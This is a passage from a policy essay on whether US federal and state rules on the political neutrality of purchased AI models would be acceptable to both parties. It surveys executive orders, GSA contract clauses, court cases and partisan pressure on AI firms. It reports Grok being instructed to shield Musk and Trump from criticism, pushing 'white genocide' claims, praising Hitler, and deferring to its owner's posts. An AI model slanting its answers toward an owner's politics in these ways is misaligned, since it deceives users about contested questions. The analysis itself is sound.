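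It might work for each party to nominate half the questions and half the raters, and for a university team to run the test and publish every answer. The method should be public and stable, as Buterin recommends, but some questions would have to stay secret until after each round, or developers could train their models to pass. Testers would need access to both the public apps and the API, and old releases would have to stay available. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because he had saved the earlier conversations, as Grok 3 is no longer available.

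## Can a government buying rule be one that either party would accept from the other?

A shared test of political bias would matter more if a government refused to buy models that failed it. The US government already has a rule about the politics of the AI models it buys. Between July 2025 and October 2026, the Trump administration issued it as an executive order, a memorandum to agencies, and three successive versions of a contract clause. The next president will inherit whatever is still in force. To apply the role-reversal test, suppose that a Democrat takes office in January 2029, keeps the wording, and appoints the people who enforce it.

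### The 2025 order

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

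The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defines DEI broadly, covering both the distortion of facts about race or sex and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order's three examples of biased models all lean left, although Grok had praised Hitler earlier in the month the order was issued.

Suppose somebody asks a federal housing chatbot why Black families are less likely than white families to own their homes. The chatbot lists several causes, including decades of discriminatory lending. A Republican official could object that the answer invokes systemic racism, which the order lists under DEI. If the vendor then removed lending from the answer, a Democratic official could object under the same order that the model no longer put historical accuracy first.

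A Democratic president could also issue a new order with only a few words changed. The original order uses the phrase "such as" to give DEI as one example of a dogma, so the new one could substitute Christian nationalism or climate denial and define it just as broadly. Few Republicans would accept that from a Democrat, so the original wording fails the test.

The order's rule on encoding covers only what developers do intentionally, which gives vendors some protection. A developer doesn't break this rule if its model picks up a lean from the training data that nobody chose. To show a violation, an official would need evidence of what the developer's staff meant to do, and would rarely have it. This limit will disappoint conservatives who, like Vance, think models lean left unless somebody intervenes. But the order's requirements that a model be truthful and be a neutral tool don't mention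 intent, so an official who couldn't prove a deliberate slant could rely on those.

The exception for judgments that users can see is the easiest part to accept from a rival. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Read literally, this would let a company sell the government a slanted model if it disclosed the slant. A disclosure rule requires a vendor to hand over documents, but not to adopt a view. It is less useful to a veteran asking about benefits, who is unlikely to read a system prompt first.

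The order also requires contracts to make the vendor pay to remove a model if an agency cancels for noncompliance after a "reasonable period to cure". It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court against the government, so neither the groups that complained about federal use of Grok nor conservatives under a Democratic administration that ignored the order could sue under it.

### What vendors must disclose

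Russell Vought, the budget director, sent agencies their instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In the memorandum, M-26-04, he repeated both principles but left out "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". Agencies had to include terms on the principles in every new solicitation for a language model. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies and give staff a way to report outputs that broke the principles.

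Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set a low minimum for disclosure. A vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback. Large developers already publish most of this. If an agency wants more, it can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Vought's example of a bias test was pairs of prompts on political topics, the approach Anthropic uses. He advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that a network learns in training.

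Agencies may also ask whether a vendor changed its model to comply with regulations from any government other than the federal one. Read literally, the question covers state regulations, such as Colorado's, as well as foreign ones, such as China's. A Democratic administration could use the same question to find out which companies had changed their models to comply with Texas regulations.

M-26-04 comes closer than the order to passing the role-reversal test, because most of it concerns documents that either party might want to see. But the agency decides whether the documents prove compliance, and Vought set no pass mark. He also told agencies to label relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which helps them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. That label could also help the government sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages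 against contractors who knowingly make false claims for payment.

The memorandum, M-26-04, lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. This is similar to the earlier idea of a neutrality test that expires unless both parties renew it, but here one appointee decides. A Democratic president will inherit the memorandum only if Trump's own budget director extends it. The order has no expiry date.

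### Three texts of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, so its standard terms affect their purchases too. It published a draft AI clause in March 2026, replaced it in June, and issued a final text that took effect on 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
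| What the duty covers | Truthfulness, and no favoring of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Same, without naming DEI | Factual answers that are accurate and objective |
| Government tests | Secret benchmarks, at any time | Secret unless the government uses them against the vendor | Automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Same | "At any time" |
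| Cost of removing the model after termination | No cap | Cap set separately for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways harsher than the order. It left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see, and it gave vendors no time to fix a problem before paying removal costs. It also required vendors to carry out, on request and "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directives that the budget office issued during the contract.

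That last requirement fails the role-reversal test badly. In the contract example near the start, the second administration had to rewrite official guidance on sex and gender that the first had attached to its contracts. Under the March draft, the first administration wouldn't have needed to write guidance. A Democratic budget director could have issued a directive about gender identity in 2029, and vendors with existing contracts would have had to implement it as far as they could.

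The March draft also gave the government a licence to use models for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. If a vendor's value specification prohibited one-sided political material, GSA's clause would have overridden it. GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain a model to meet this requirement. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) asked for changes to the licence on behalf of a civil rights coalition. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* pointed out that the draft appeared shortly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over similar terms.

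GSA removed the licence and the ban on refusals in June but made the neutrality requirement stricter. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes this as the only area where the new draft was tougher on vendors. A vendor could no longer defend itself by showing that it had made commercial efforts. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes a new list of ways vendors must not embed partisan judgments, including through their choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

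Dropping the reference to DEI made the June draft look more even-handed, but it may also have made it riskier for the party that wrote it. While the clause named DEI, vendors could guess what GSA objected to, and a Democratic official who wanted to punish a conservative model would have had to explain why its views belonged in the same category as DEI. With only "ideological dogmas" in the text, that official would not have to make that case. A neutral-sounding rule passes the role-reversal test only if it also limits what the enforcer can decide.

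The June draft did limit enforcement in some ways. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes new requirements for the government to give written notice, explain the basis for its finding, and let the vendor fix the problem before the vendor owes removal costs. But the government could still test a model as often as it liked, and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it used them against the vendor.

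That would let an official keep testing until a model failed. In the earlier calculation, a 30-question test wrongly flagged 10% of balanced models. If an official ran ten such tests with fresh questions, a balanced model would have a 65% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The official would then have to explain the failure but could keep the passes secret. Even with 400 questions per test and a 5% error rate, that chance would be 40%.

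### The October text

The final clause dropped most of the neutrality language. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must now use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions, prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty.

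A Democratic administration enforcing this text could no longer accuse a vendor of favouring a dogma. It could still argue that a model doesn't prioritise scientific inquiry if it tells climate sceptics that warming is mostly natural, as Grok did in some of Timoneda's conversations. The vendor could answer with evidence about the science and its own efforts, and many people in both parties could accept that dispute as fair. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thought the shorter clause left less room for abuse than the earlier ones, but warned that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

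The powers that GSA kept are the greater danger. The government may test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content", and any other factors it chooses. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what ideological content meant, and that officials might use the phrase to label content they disliked and refuse to work with its maker. Vendors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA cut the list of principles from the clause.

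The new wording also lets the government suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. If an agency terminates a $10 million order for cause, the vendor owes at most $2.5 million towards removing the model. An agency that only wants to frighten the vendor can instead suspend the model without showing that the vendor did anything wrong. A Democratic appointee could suspend Grok the week after it embarrassed the president, which should worry Republicans.

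GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its usual regulations before formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), expected formal rulemaking to follow. Until then GSA can rescind the clause, so a new administration could restore the March wording, but name a different dogma, about as quickly as the current one dropped it.

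### Why the wording changed

Vendors had been asking for most of these changes. GSA held two rounds of public comment and received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes companies' objections. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its platform, said it made no sense to hold it responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried about developers who release models freely and have no relationship with the government.

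Neutrality raised the same problem of control, because most contractors use or adapt a model that somebody else trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) says that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The coalition pointed out that they can document their own prompts and sample a model's outputs but can't inspect its training data. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, which is close to what GSA eventually required. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, focused on the clause's scope, data ownership and the duties it passed down to suppliers.

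Other commenters thought the neutrality principles could not work, no matter who supplied the model. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology companies, noted that every developer has to choose its training data. If one person can call any such choice ideological, nearly every model breaks the rule. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and told Will that the requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable.

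Two comments did raise the possibility of a change in government. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that the government's methods of testing models "could change when government administrations and agency heads change". EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other civil society groups in warning that developers might alter their models to suit a particular administration's political objectives. GSA had therefore received part of the reciprocity argument.

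There is no evidence that this part persuaded the agency. GSA's spokesperson said it had revised the clause to reduce duplicated work for vendors, clarify their obligations and "improve commercial workability". The agency kept the open-ended tests and widened the power to suspend a model, the two provisions officials would have had most reason to give up if they had been worried about a Democratic successor.

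The result still moved towards a rule that both parties could accept, because vendors' interests partly overlap with those of the party out of power. A company that expects to sell to Republicans now and Democrats later wants clear duties and limited penalties under both, and its lobbyists can push for these even when the opposition has no say in the rule. But vendors mostly care about cost, so they might prefer a precise instruction to give one-sided answers about immigration over a vague instruction to be neutral. They could comply with the precise one by adding a paragraph to a prompt.

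### The principles return at the Pentagon

GSA's revisions didn't change the president's order, which still applies across the government. On 20 October, the day after GSA's final text took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent its buyers a memorandum reminding them that compliance with both principles is mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the memorandum came with sample wording for solicitations and contracts, which each part of the department may adapt to the risks of what it is buying.

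A company selling the same model to two agencies may therefore have to promise ideological neutrality to one and only reasonable efforts at accuracy to the other. Flexible templates would let officials in a hostile administration write strict terms for a vendor they disliked and mild ones for a vendor they preferred. A uniform rule would force them to treat political friends and opponents alike. Vermeule thought this kind of generality could keep lawmakers honest.

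### Buying rules in the states

Republicans and Democrats govern different states at the same time, so neither party has to wait for an election to see how the other would use a buying rule.

In January 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state government devices. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, did the same ten days later, citing concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship. This kind of rule easily passes the role-reversal test because neither party expects the other to use it against its own supporters.

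Rules about bias at home are harder for both parties to accept. In March 2026 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, told officials to develop certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would explain their safeguards against harmful bias, civil rights violations and other harms. A Republican governor who inherited such a certification could decide that a model's reluctance to discuss crime rates by race was a harmful bias against the truth. Unless the state defines "harmful bias" further, an enforcer can interpret it about as freely as "ideological dogmas".

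Vendors must also obey state laws that apply whether or not the state is a customer. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Like the federal order's ban on intentional encoding, the Texas law requires intent, and evidence that a system affects groups differently isn't enough on its own to prove it. Colorado's 2024 statute, as enacted, also covered unlawful differences in impact.

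A vendor can satisfy both if it avoids intentional discrimination and corrects unlawful effects. The conflict arises when a correction looks to the other party like a deliberate political judgment. For example, a vendor might change a model after finding that it described job applicants with Black-sounding names less favorably. Colorado could see the change as compliance, while a federal official could call it DEI and ask the vendor to disclose it under M-26-04.

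Under both Newsom's certifications and Vought's disclosure rules, vendors describe what they do about bias. The two parties might therefore agree on a shared set of documents, even though they would look for different faults in them.

### What the First Amendment allows

The government's freedom as a buyer has limits. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the family-planning case mentioned earlier, the ban on abortion counselling applied only to the project the government funded. A clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program paid for with other money.

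*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) was about groups that received federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress had required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The groups feared that this would make it harder to work with the prostitutes they were trying to protect from infection. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what a federal program pays for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program. He put the requirement in the second category because a group can't profess a belief while spending federal money and then claim to be neutral the rest of the time.

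Under these decisions, an agency may tell a vendor how the agency's own chatbot should explain the agency's benefits. It may not require the company to declare that systemic racism does or doesn't exist as a condition of a contract. It also generally may not cancel a contract to punish a company for what its public chatbot says about the president. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment can protect contractors from retaliation for their speech. The contractor was a Kansas trash hauler who had criticised the county's commissioners.

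Training is harder to classify, because one underlying model often serves both the government and the public. A federal system prompt changes only the government's version, much as the rule in *Rust* affected only the funded project, but a condition on training data may change the answers everyone gets. The June draft covered the selection of training data, and the October text still covers how vendors train a model. A company could build a separate model for the government, but the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that this would cost far too much.

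A vendor could argue that the government is controlling speech outside the contract if the only affordable way to comply is to change the vendor's public model. The government could answer that it is only describing the product it wants and that the vendor is free not to sell it. Neither Supreme Court decision settles this question. The White House seems to have recognized the problem, since the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

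A court might not strike down a government buying rule just because it puts a vague term like "objectivity" in contracts. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told an arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. It reasoned that vague criteria are a less serious constitutional problem when the government is funding something than when it is punishing people.

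These limits protect vendors better than they protect voters. A government may take a side when it speaks for itself, so the First Amendment wouldn't generally stop a president from buying a chatbot that argues for the president's policies. If the parties want federal chatbots to be neutral, they will have to write a rule that requires neutrality.

### A clause that could pass

The five texts contain most of what such a rule needs. It could take its disclosures from M-26-04, its written notice and chance to fix problems from the June draft, and its cap on costs from the October text. The rule could also require the government, as the Association for Competitive Technology suggested, to describe its benchmarks in general terms when it signs the contract and not change that description afterwards. The government could still keep the exact questions secret.

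The rule might require a vendor to correct a model that gives one political side better answers than the other when their requests match. An administration would have to report every test it ran, including the ones the model passed. It could suspend a model for a security emergency, but it could suspend one for political bias only if the vendor had failed to fix a proven fault within, say, 60 days. Later directives would apply only to new contracts.

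Under that clause, a Democratic official who wanted to remove Grok would have had to show that it treated the two sides unequally. That would have been difficult because Grok 4 scored high on Anthropic's test. A Republican official would have had the same difficulty with Claude. Republicans might reasonably want the clause to cover direct questions as well, which would put GPT-5.5 at risk of removal. Democrats could accept this if the same threshold applied to a right-leaning model.

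A clause that covers only vendors would still leave a large gap, because an agency can buy a neutral model and then write a slanted system prompt for it. Agencies should therefore have to publish the political instructions they give their own chatbots, including America.gov, as vendors disclose theirs.

Somebody other than the agency also has to judge complaints. Federal spending laws offer a rough precedent. For decades they have barred agencies from using federal money for unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", and Congress has kept the ban under both parties. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, gives opinions on suspected breaches. In 2005, under George W. Bush, it found that the Education Department had broken the ban by paying a commentator to promote the president's schools law. In 2015, under Barack Obama, it found that the Environmental Protection Agency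 had broken it with a social media campaign. The office can't punish an agency on its own, but it is outside the administration it judges.

GSA couldn't make such a clause last, because the agency's next head could withdraw it. Congress could put it in a statute and delay its start until the next presidential inauguration, on 20 January 2029.

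## Do rivals restrain themselves, or retaliate?

Congress hasn't passed a clause like that, and one would cover only what the government buys. Officials can also pressure AI companies with letters, investigations and blacklists, and an owner can rewrite a chatbot's instructions overnight. The bargain version of the reciprocity argument works only if rivals answer restraint with restraint. The best available evidence on whether they do is how politicians and owners have used these other powers since 2023.

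### The record since 2023

The table sorts the main moves into four types. A first use is when one side uses a means of influence that its rival hasn't used in a comparable way. A reply in kind answers such a move, and a reversal undoes one. Restraint is when a side passes up a chance to tilt a model's political answers. Some moves fit none of these types because they weren't about political answers.

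| Date | Who, and by what means | Target | Stated reason | Outcome | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | President Biden, executive order | Large developers and federal agencies | Safety and civil rights | Trump revoked it | First use, if it was a tilt |
| Feb 2024 | Google, hidden image instructions | Gemini's users | Showing a range of people | Google paused images of people | Owner's first use, then reversal |
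| Aug 2024 | Five secretaries of state, letter | Grok | False ballot deadlines | Grok sent voters to an official site | Restraint |
| Jan 2025 | President Trump, repeal | Biden's order | Burdens on AI companies | Biden's requirements ended | Reversal |
| Feb–May 2025 | xAI staff, prompt changes | Grok's users | None; xAI called them unauthorised | xAI undid them | Owner-side first use, then reversal |
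| Mar 2025 | House Republicans, letters | 16 companies | Suspected pressure by Biden's officials | No known finding about chatbots | Reply to an alleged first use |
| July 2025 | xAI, new instructions | Grok's users | Bias in the media | Praise of Hitler, then an apology | Reply in kind, by Musk's account |
| July 2025 | Missouri's attorney general, inquiry | Four companies | Chatbots ranked Trump last on antisemitism | He left office that year | First use by a state |
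| July 2025 | Senator Markey, letters | Six developers | Trump's order was unconstitutional | Several companies stayed silent | Restraint, in opposition |
| Jan 2026 | California's attorney general and three senators | xAI, Apple and Google | Sexual images of real people | xAI limited image editing | Not about political answers |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | Defense Secretary Hegseth, risk designation | Anthropic | Limits on military use | Courts disagreed | First use, not about political answers |
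| June 2026 | Commerce Department, export controls | Anthropic | Security | Models returned after 19 days | First use, not about political answers |
| Oct 2026 | Two House Democrats, letter | President Trump | Whether Grok influenced policy | Unresolved | Scrutiny of a user, not of a model |

Most of the labels are debatable, including the first. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and directed agencies to guard against discrimination by AI in areas such as housing and hiring. It set no rules for how chatbots should discuss politics. But conservatives such as Chau regard the order's equity goals as a political programme, and on that view Biden moved first.

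Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and in July he added the neutrality rule for federal purchases. His administration had thus replaced its rival's tool with one that targets what models say much more directly.

### Republican investigations

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 companies for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating content. Roose called these requests subpoenas, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* lists them as letters "for information", which can't compel anyone to answer. The companies knew subpoenas might follow, though, because a week earlier Jordan had subpoenaed Google's parent, Alphabet, about an alleged censorship campaign with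 the same administration.

The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists all 16 companies, and xAI isn't among them. The 16 are exactly the companies that had signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety, which xAI had not. That may explain the omission, though it looks like favouritism towards Musk, who was then working for Trump. Jordan asked what officials had said to companies, and he didn't ask anyone to change a model. A Democrat worried about secret pressure from Trump's officials would want the same kind of documents.

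Andrew Bailey's actions that July as Missouri's attorney general are harder to defend. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) quoted a nonprofit group's request that chatbots rank the last five presidents "specifically in regards to antisemitism". Several had put Trump last. According to *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, by the free-speech group FIRE, Bailey told OpenAI that this was "objectively" wrong, citing Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, the Abraham Accords and his Jewish relatives. FIRE also noted that Bailey had threatened to investigate the company.

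Reasonable people can disagree about such a ranking, so no official can show that one order is factually wrong. Bailey also could have explained the answers without assuming bad intent. Experts cited by The Forward, a Jewish news outlet, said that unless evidence from inside the companies shows otherwise, such answers often just reflect the internet's conflicting views.

Bailey also fails the role-reversal test by his own earlier standard. Missouri had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts about vaccines and elections, and had won in the lower courts. Bailey's office defended those rulings at the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri*, but lost in June 2024 because the plaintiffs couldn't show standing to sue. Thirteen months later Bailey was pressing companies over speech himself. He could say that Democrats had started it and got away with it,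 but his letters would then be retaliation for something Democrats had done to a different industry.

### What Google and xAI said about their own tilts

Google's hidden instructions on diversity lasted only weeks after people saw the results. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that some answers had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Gemini began drawing people again that August.

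Google did this while its users were laughing at it, without any official forcing it to. The mistake was visible in every picture, but a skewed paragraph about tax policy is much harder to spot.

xAI changed Grok's instructions at least four times in 2025 in ways that bore on politics, and its explanations varied:

- In February users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who hadn't asked permission, and xAI removed the line.
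- In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk, who was born there, had been making similar claims. xAI said somebody had altered the prompt without authority, and that telling Grok what to say on a political topic broke its policies. It promised tighter review and began publishing its prompts.
- In early July, after Musk's complaints about Grok's sources, xAI told it to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The "MechaHitler" posts followed within days. xAI apologised and said that faulty code had been live for 16 hours.
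- Later that month users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering a contested question. xAI explained that the model was trying to work out what its maker thought, and told it to rely on independent analysis.

The July instruction about the media is the clearest case of a deliberate choice by xAI. The company disowned the two earlier changes, and Grok's habit of consulting Musk's views may have been an accident of training. Musk has always presented Grok as an answer to chatbots that were already "woke", which would make his changes retaliation in kind. But none of those chatbots' makers had instructed their own chatbot to protect a named politician from criticism.

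In all four cases, xAI changed course after outsiders noticed the problem. It had also begun publishing its prompts, which made a later tilt introduced through them easier to catch. So owners do back down, but mostly when a tilt is crude enough to embarrass them. xAI made no such apology for Grok 4.3's one-sided agreement with conservatives on abortion, which Timoneda found.

### How Democrats responded to Grok

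Democrats had a grievance against Grok even before Trump returned to office. After Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok falsely told users that it was too late to change the ballot in nine states. In August five secretaries of state, four Democrats and one Republican, wrote to Musk and asked him to send voters to a reliable website instead. Later that month X had Grok direct such users to Vote.gov, a correction that any party would want from its opponents.

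Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, came closest to an explicit statement of restraint. On 23 July 2025, the day Trump signed his purchasing order, Markey (2025) urged developers to fight it. He thought the claims of left-wing bias were baseless, but added that using political power to alter companies' speech would be dangerous and unconstitutional "even if the claims of bias were accurate". That principle would also protect a chatbot that leaned right. His office's *Sen. Markey Urges AI Companies to Reject Trump’s Unconstitutional “Anti-Woke” AI Actions* (2025) shows that he sent the same message to xAI.

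His evidence of a double standard was weaker. He quoted Grok's statement that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", and asked why Republicans hadn't objected. A chatbot's account of its own training is usually unreliable, and Grok's may have come from posts on X.

Markey also gave up nothing by showing restraint, because he had no power over federal contracts. He sounded different in November 2022, when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate. In a quarrel with Musk over fake accounts on Twitter, he reminded Musk that federal agencies were already looking into his businesses and wrote, "Fix your companies. Or Congress will." The dispute wasn't about politics or AI, but it suggests that his principles are easier to state when his party is out of power.

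Other Democrats have challenged Grok for reasons that have little to do with its opinions. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's contract with xAI, citing Grok's antisemitic posts and possible favouritism. In January 2026 people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs, which officials of either party could object to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and Markey and two other senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores until Musk fixed the problem.

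Most recently, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked Trump to preserve everything he and his staff had typed into chatbots on official business. They acted after *Time* reported that Trump had spent hours with Musk in the Oval Office asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. They want to know whether Grok has influenced White House policy, but their request also covers ChatGPT and Claude (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*). They were investigating the president's use of a model and made no demand about its answers.

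None of these Democrats asked xAI to make Grok more liberal. On the face of it, their response to the owner's biasing of the model was close to restraint.

### Did both parties have the same chance?

Both parties have held the presidency for a similar length of time since chatbots became popular. Biden had nearly 26 months in office after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Trump had served between 22 and 23 months of his second term by early December 2026. A simple count of federal actions will show Republicans doing more because they have held the presidency since January 2025, but Biden's administration issued no order about chatbots' political opinions in its longer period.

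But the Biden administration had less reason to attack AI companies. Far fewer people used chatbots then, and existing models already leaned towards Democrats, if they leaned at all. Grok appeared only in November 2023, and Musk endorsed Trump only in July 2024, so Biden had about six months in which an open ally of his opponent owned an important AI company. The administration's restraint therefore doesn't show much forbearance.

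Congress is not a useful comparison. Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023, so no Democrat has chaired a House committee since chatbots became popular.

State attorneys general make a fairer test, because both parties have held dozens of these offices throughout, with broadly similar powers over consumer protection. The contrast is sharper there. Missouri's Republican attorney general used his office to dispute an opinion about Trump, while the prominent Democratic investigation of Grok was about sexual images. This fits Fishkin and Pozen's view that Republicans use more aggressive tactics, but it is only one case on each side, and Missouri's attorney general is not typical of Republicans.

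We can learn even less from the record about how a party would respond to restraint. Take two of the rivals imagined earlier. The first tilts 90% of the time after provocation and 40% of the time after restraint. The second tilts 90% of the time after provocation and 85% of the time after restraint. Suppose an observer thinks Republicans are equally likely to be either kind, then sees them use their power over AI in 2025. If Biden's order was a provocation, both kinds would have done this 90% of the time, so the observer learns nothing about which kind Republicans are. If Biden showed restraint, the chance that they are the second kind rises from 50% to 68% (0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.40)).

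The answer depends on how one reads Biden's order, which the parties dispute. The 68% figure is also far from proof. The presidency has changed parties only once since chatbots became popular, and one change can't show whether restraint works.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Restraint would depend less on the parties' goodwill if courts stopped officials on both sides from bullying developers. The main precedent is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then New York's chief regulator of insurance and banking, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA, the country's main gun lobby. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped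 insuring gun groups.

An official may criticise a group and try hard to persuade companies to drop it. But according to the Court, she may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", either directly or by threatening a company that the group relies on. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's words and tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. Power matters a great deal because the same words are more frightening from a regulator than from a newspaper columnist.

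By this standard, Markey's 2025 letters to AI companies were not coercive. He was one senator in the minority, urging companies to resist the government, and he could do little to them if they didn't. Bailey's letters were much closer to coercion. He could investigate and sue, he named the answer he disliked, and he gave the companies until 23 July to explain themselves. Jordan's letters fall somewhere between, since he had subpoena power but asked only for records.

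The senators' request to Apple and Google about Grok resembles Vullo's alleged offer because it targeted xAI through companies it depends on. But the senators were in the minority and were complaining about images that are often illegal. If a Democratic chairman sent Apple the same request in 2027 over Grok's answers on immigration, it would look much more like *Vullo*.

*Vullo* is also a small success for the role-reversal test. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA before the Court, although the two disagree about guns. The Court ruled against a regulator who had served a Democratic governor, and the same rule now protects AI companies from a Republican attorney general and would protect xAI from a Democratic one.

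Its weakness is that somebody has to sue. In *Murthy*, the people whose posts had disappeared couldn't prove that officials were responsible. A voter who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot would find that even harder to prove, since the training data might be the cause. Developers could sue more easily, but they may not want to sue a customer. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Roose she was surprised at how easily such powerful companies had given in. Officials also face little personal risk. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

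### Anthropic and the levers a successor would inherit

Anthropic did sue. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on the use of its AI, so the case shows less about partisan answers than about what a future administration could do to a company it disliked.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 26 February Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Trump told the whole government to stop using its products. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

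The two designations went to different courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, threw out the first designation along with Trump's government-wide ban. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found that officials had unlawfully retaliated. She wrote that they could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic’s critique of the Administration’s views" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

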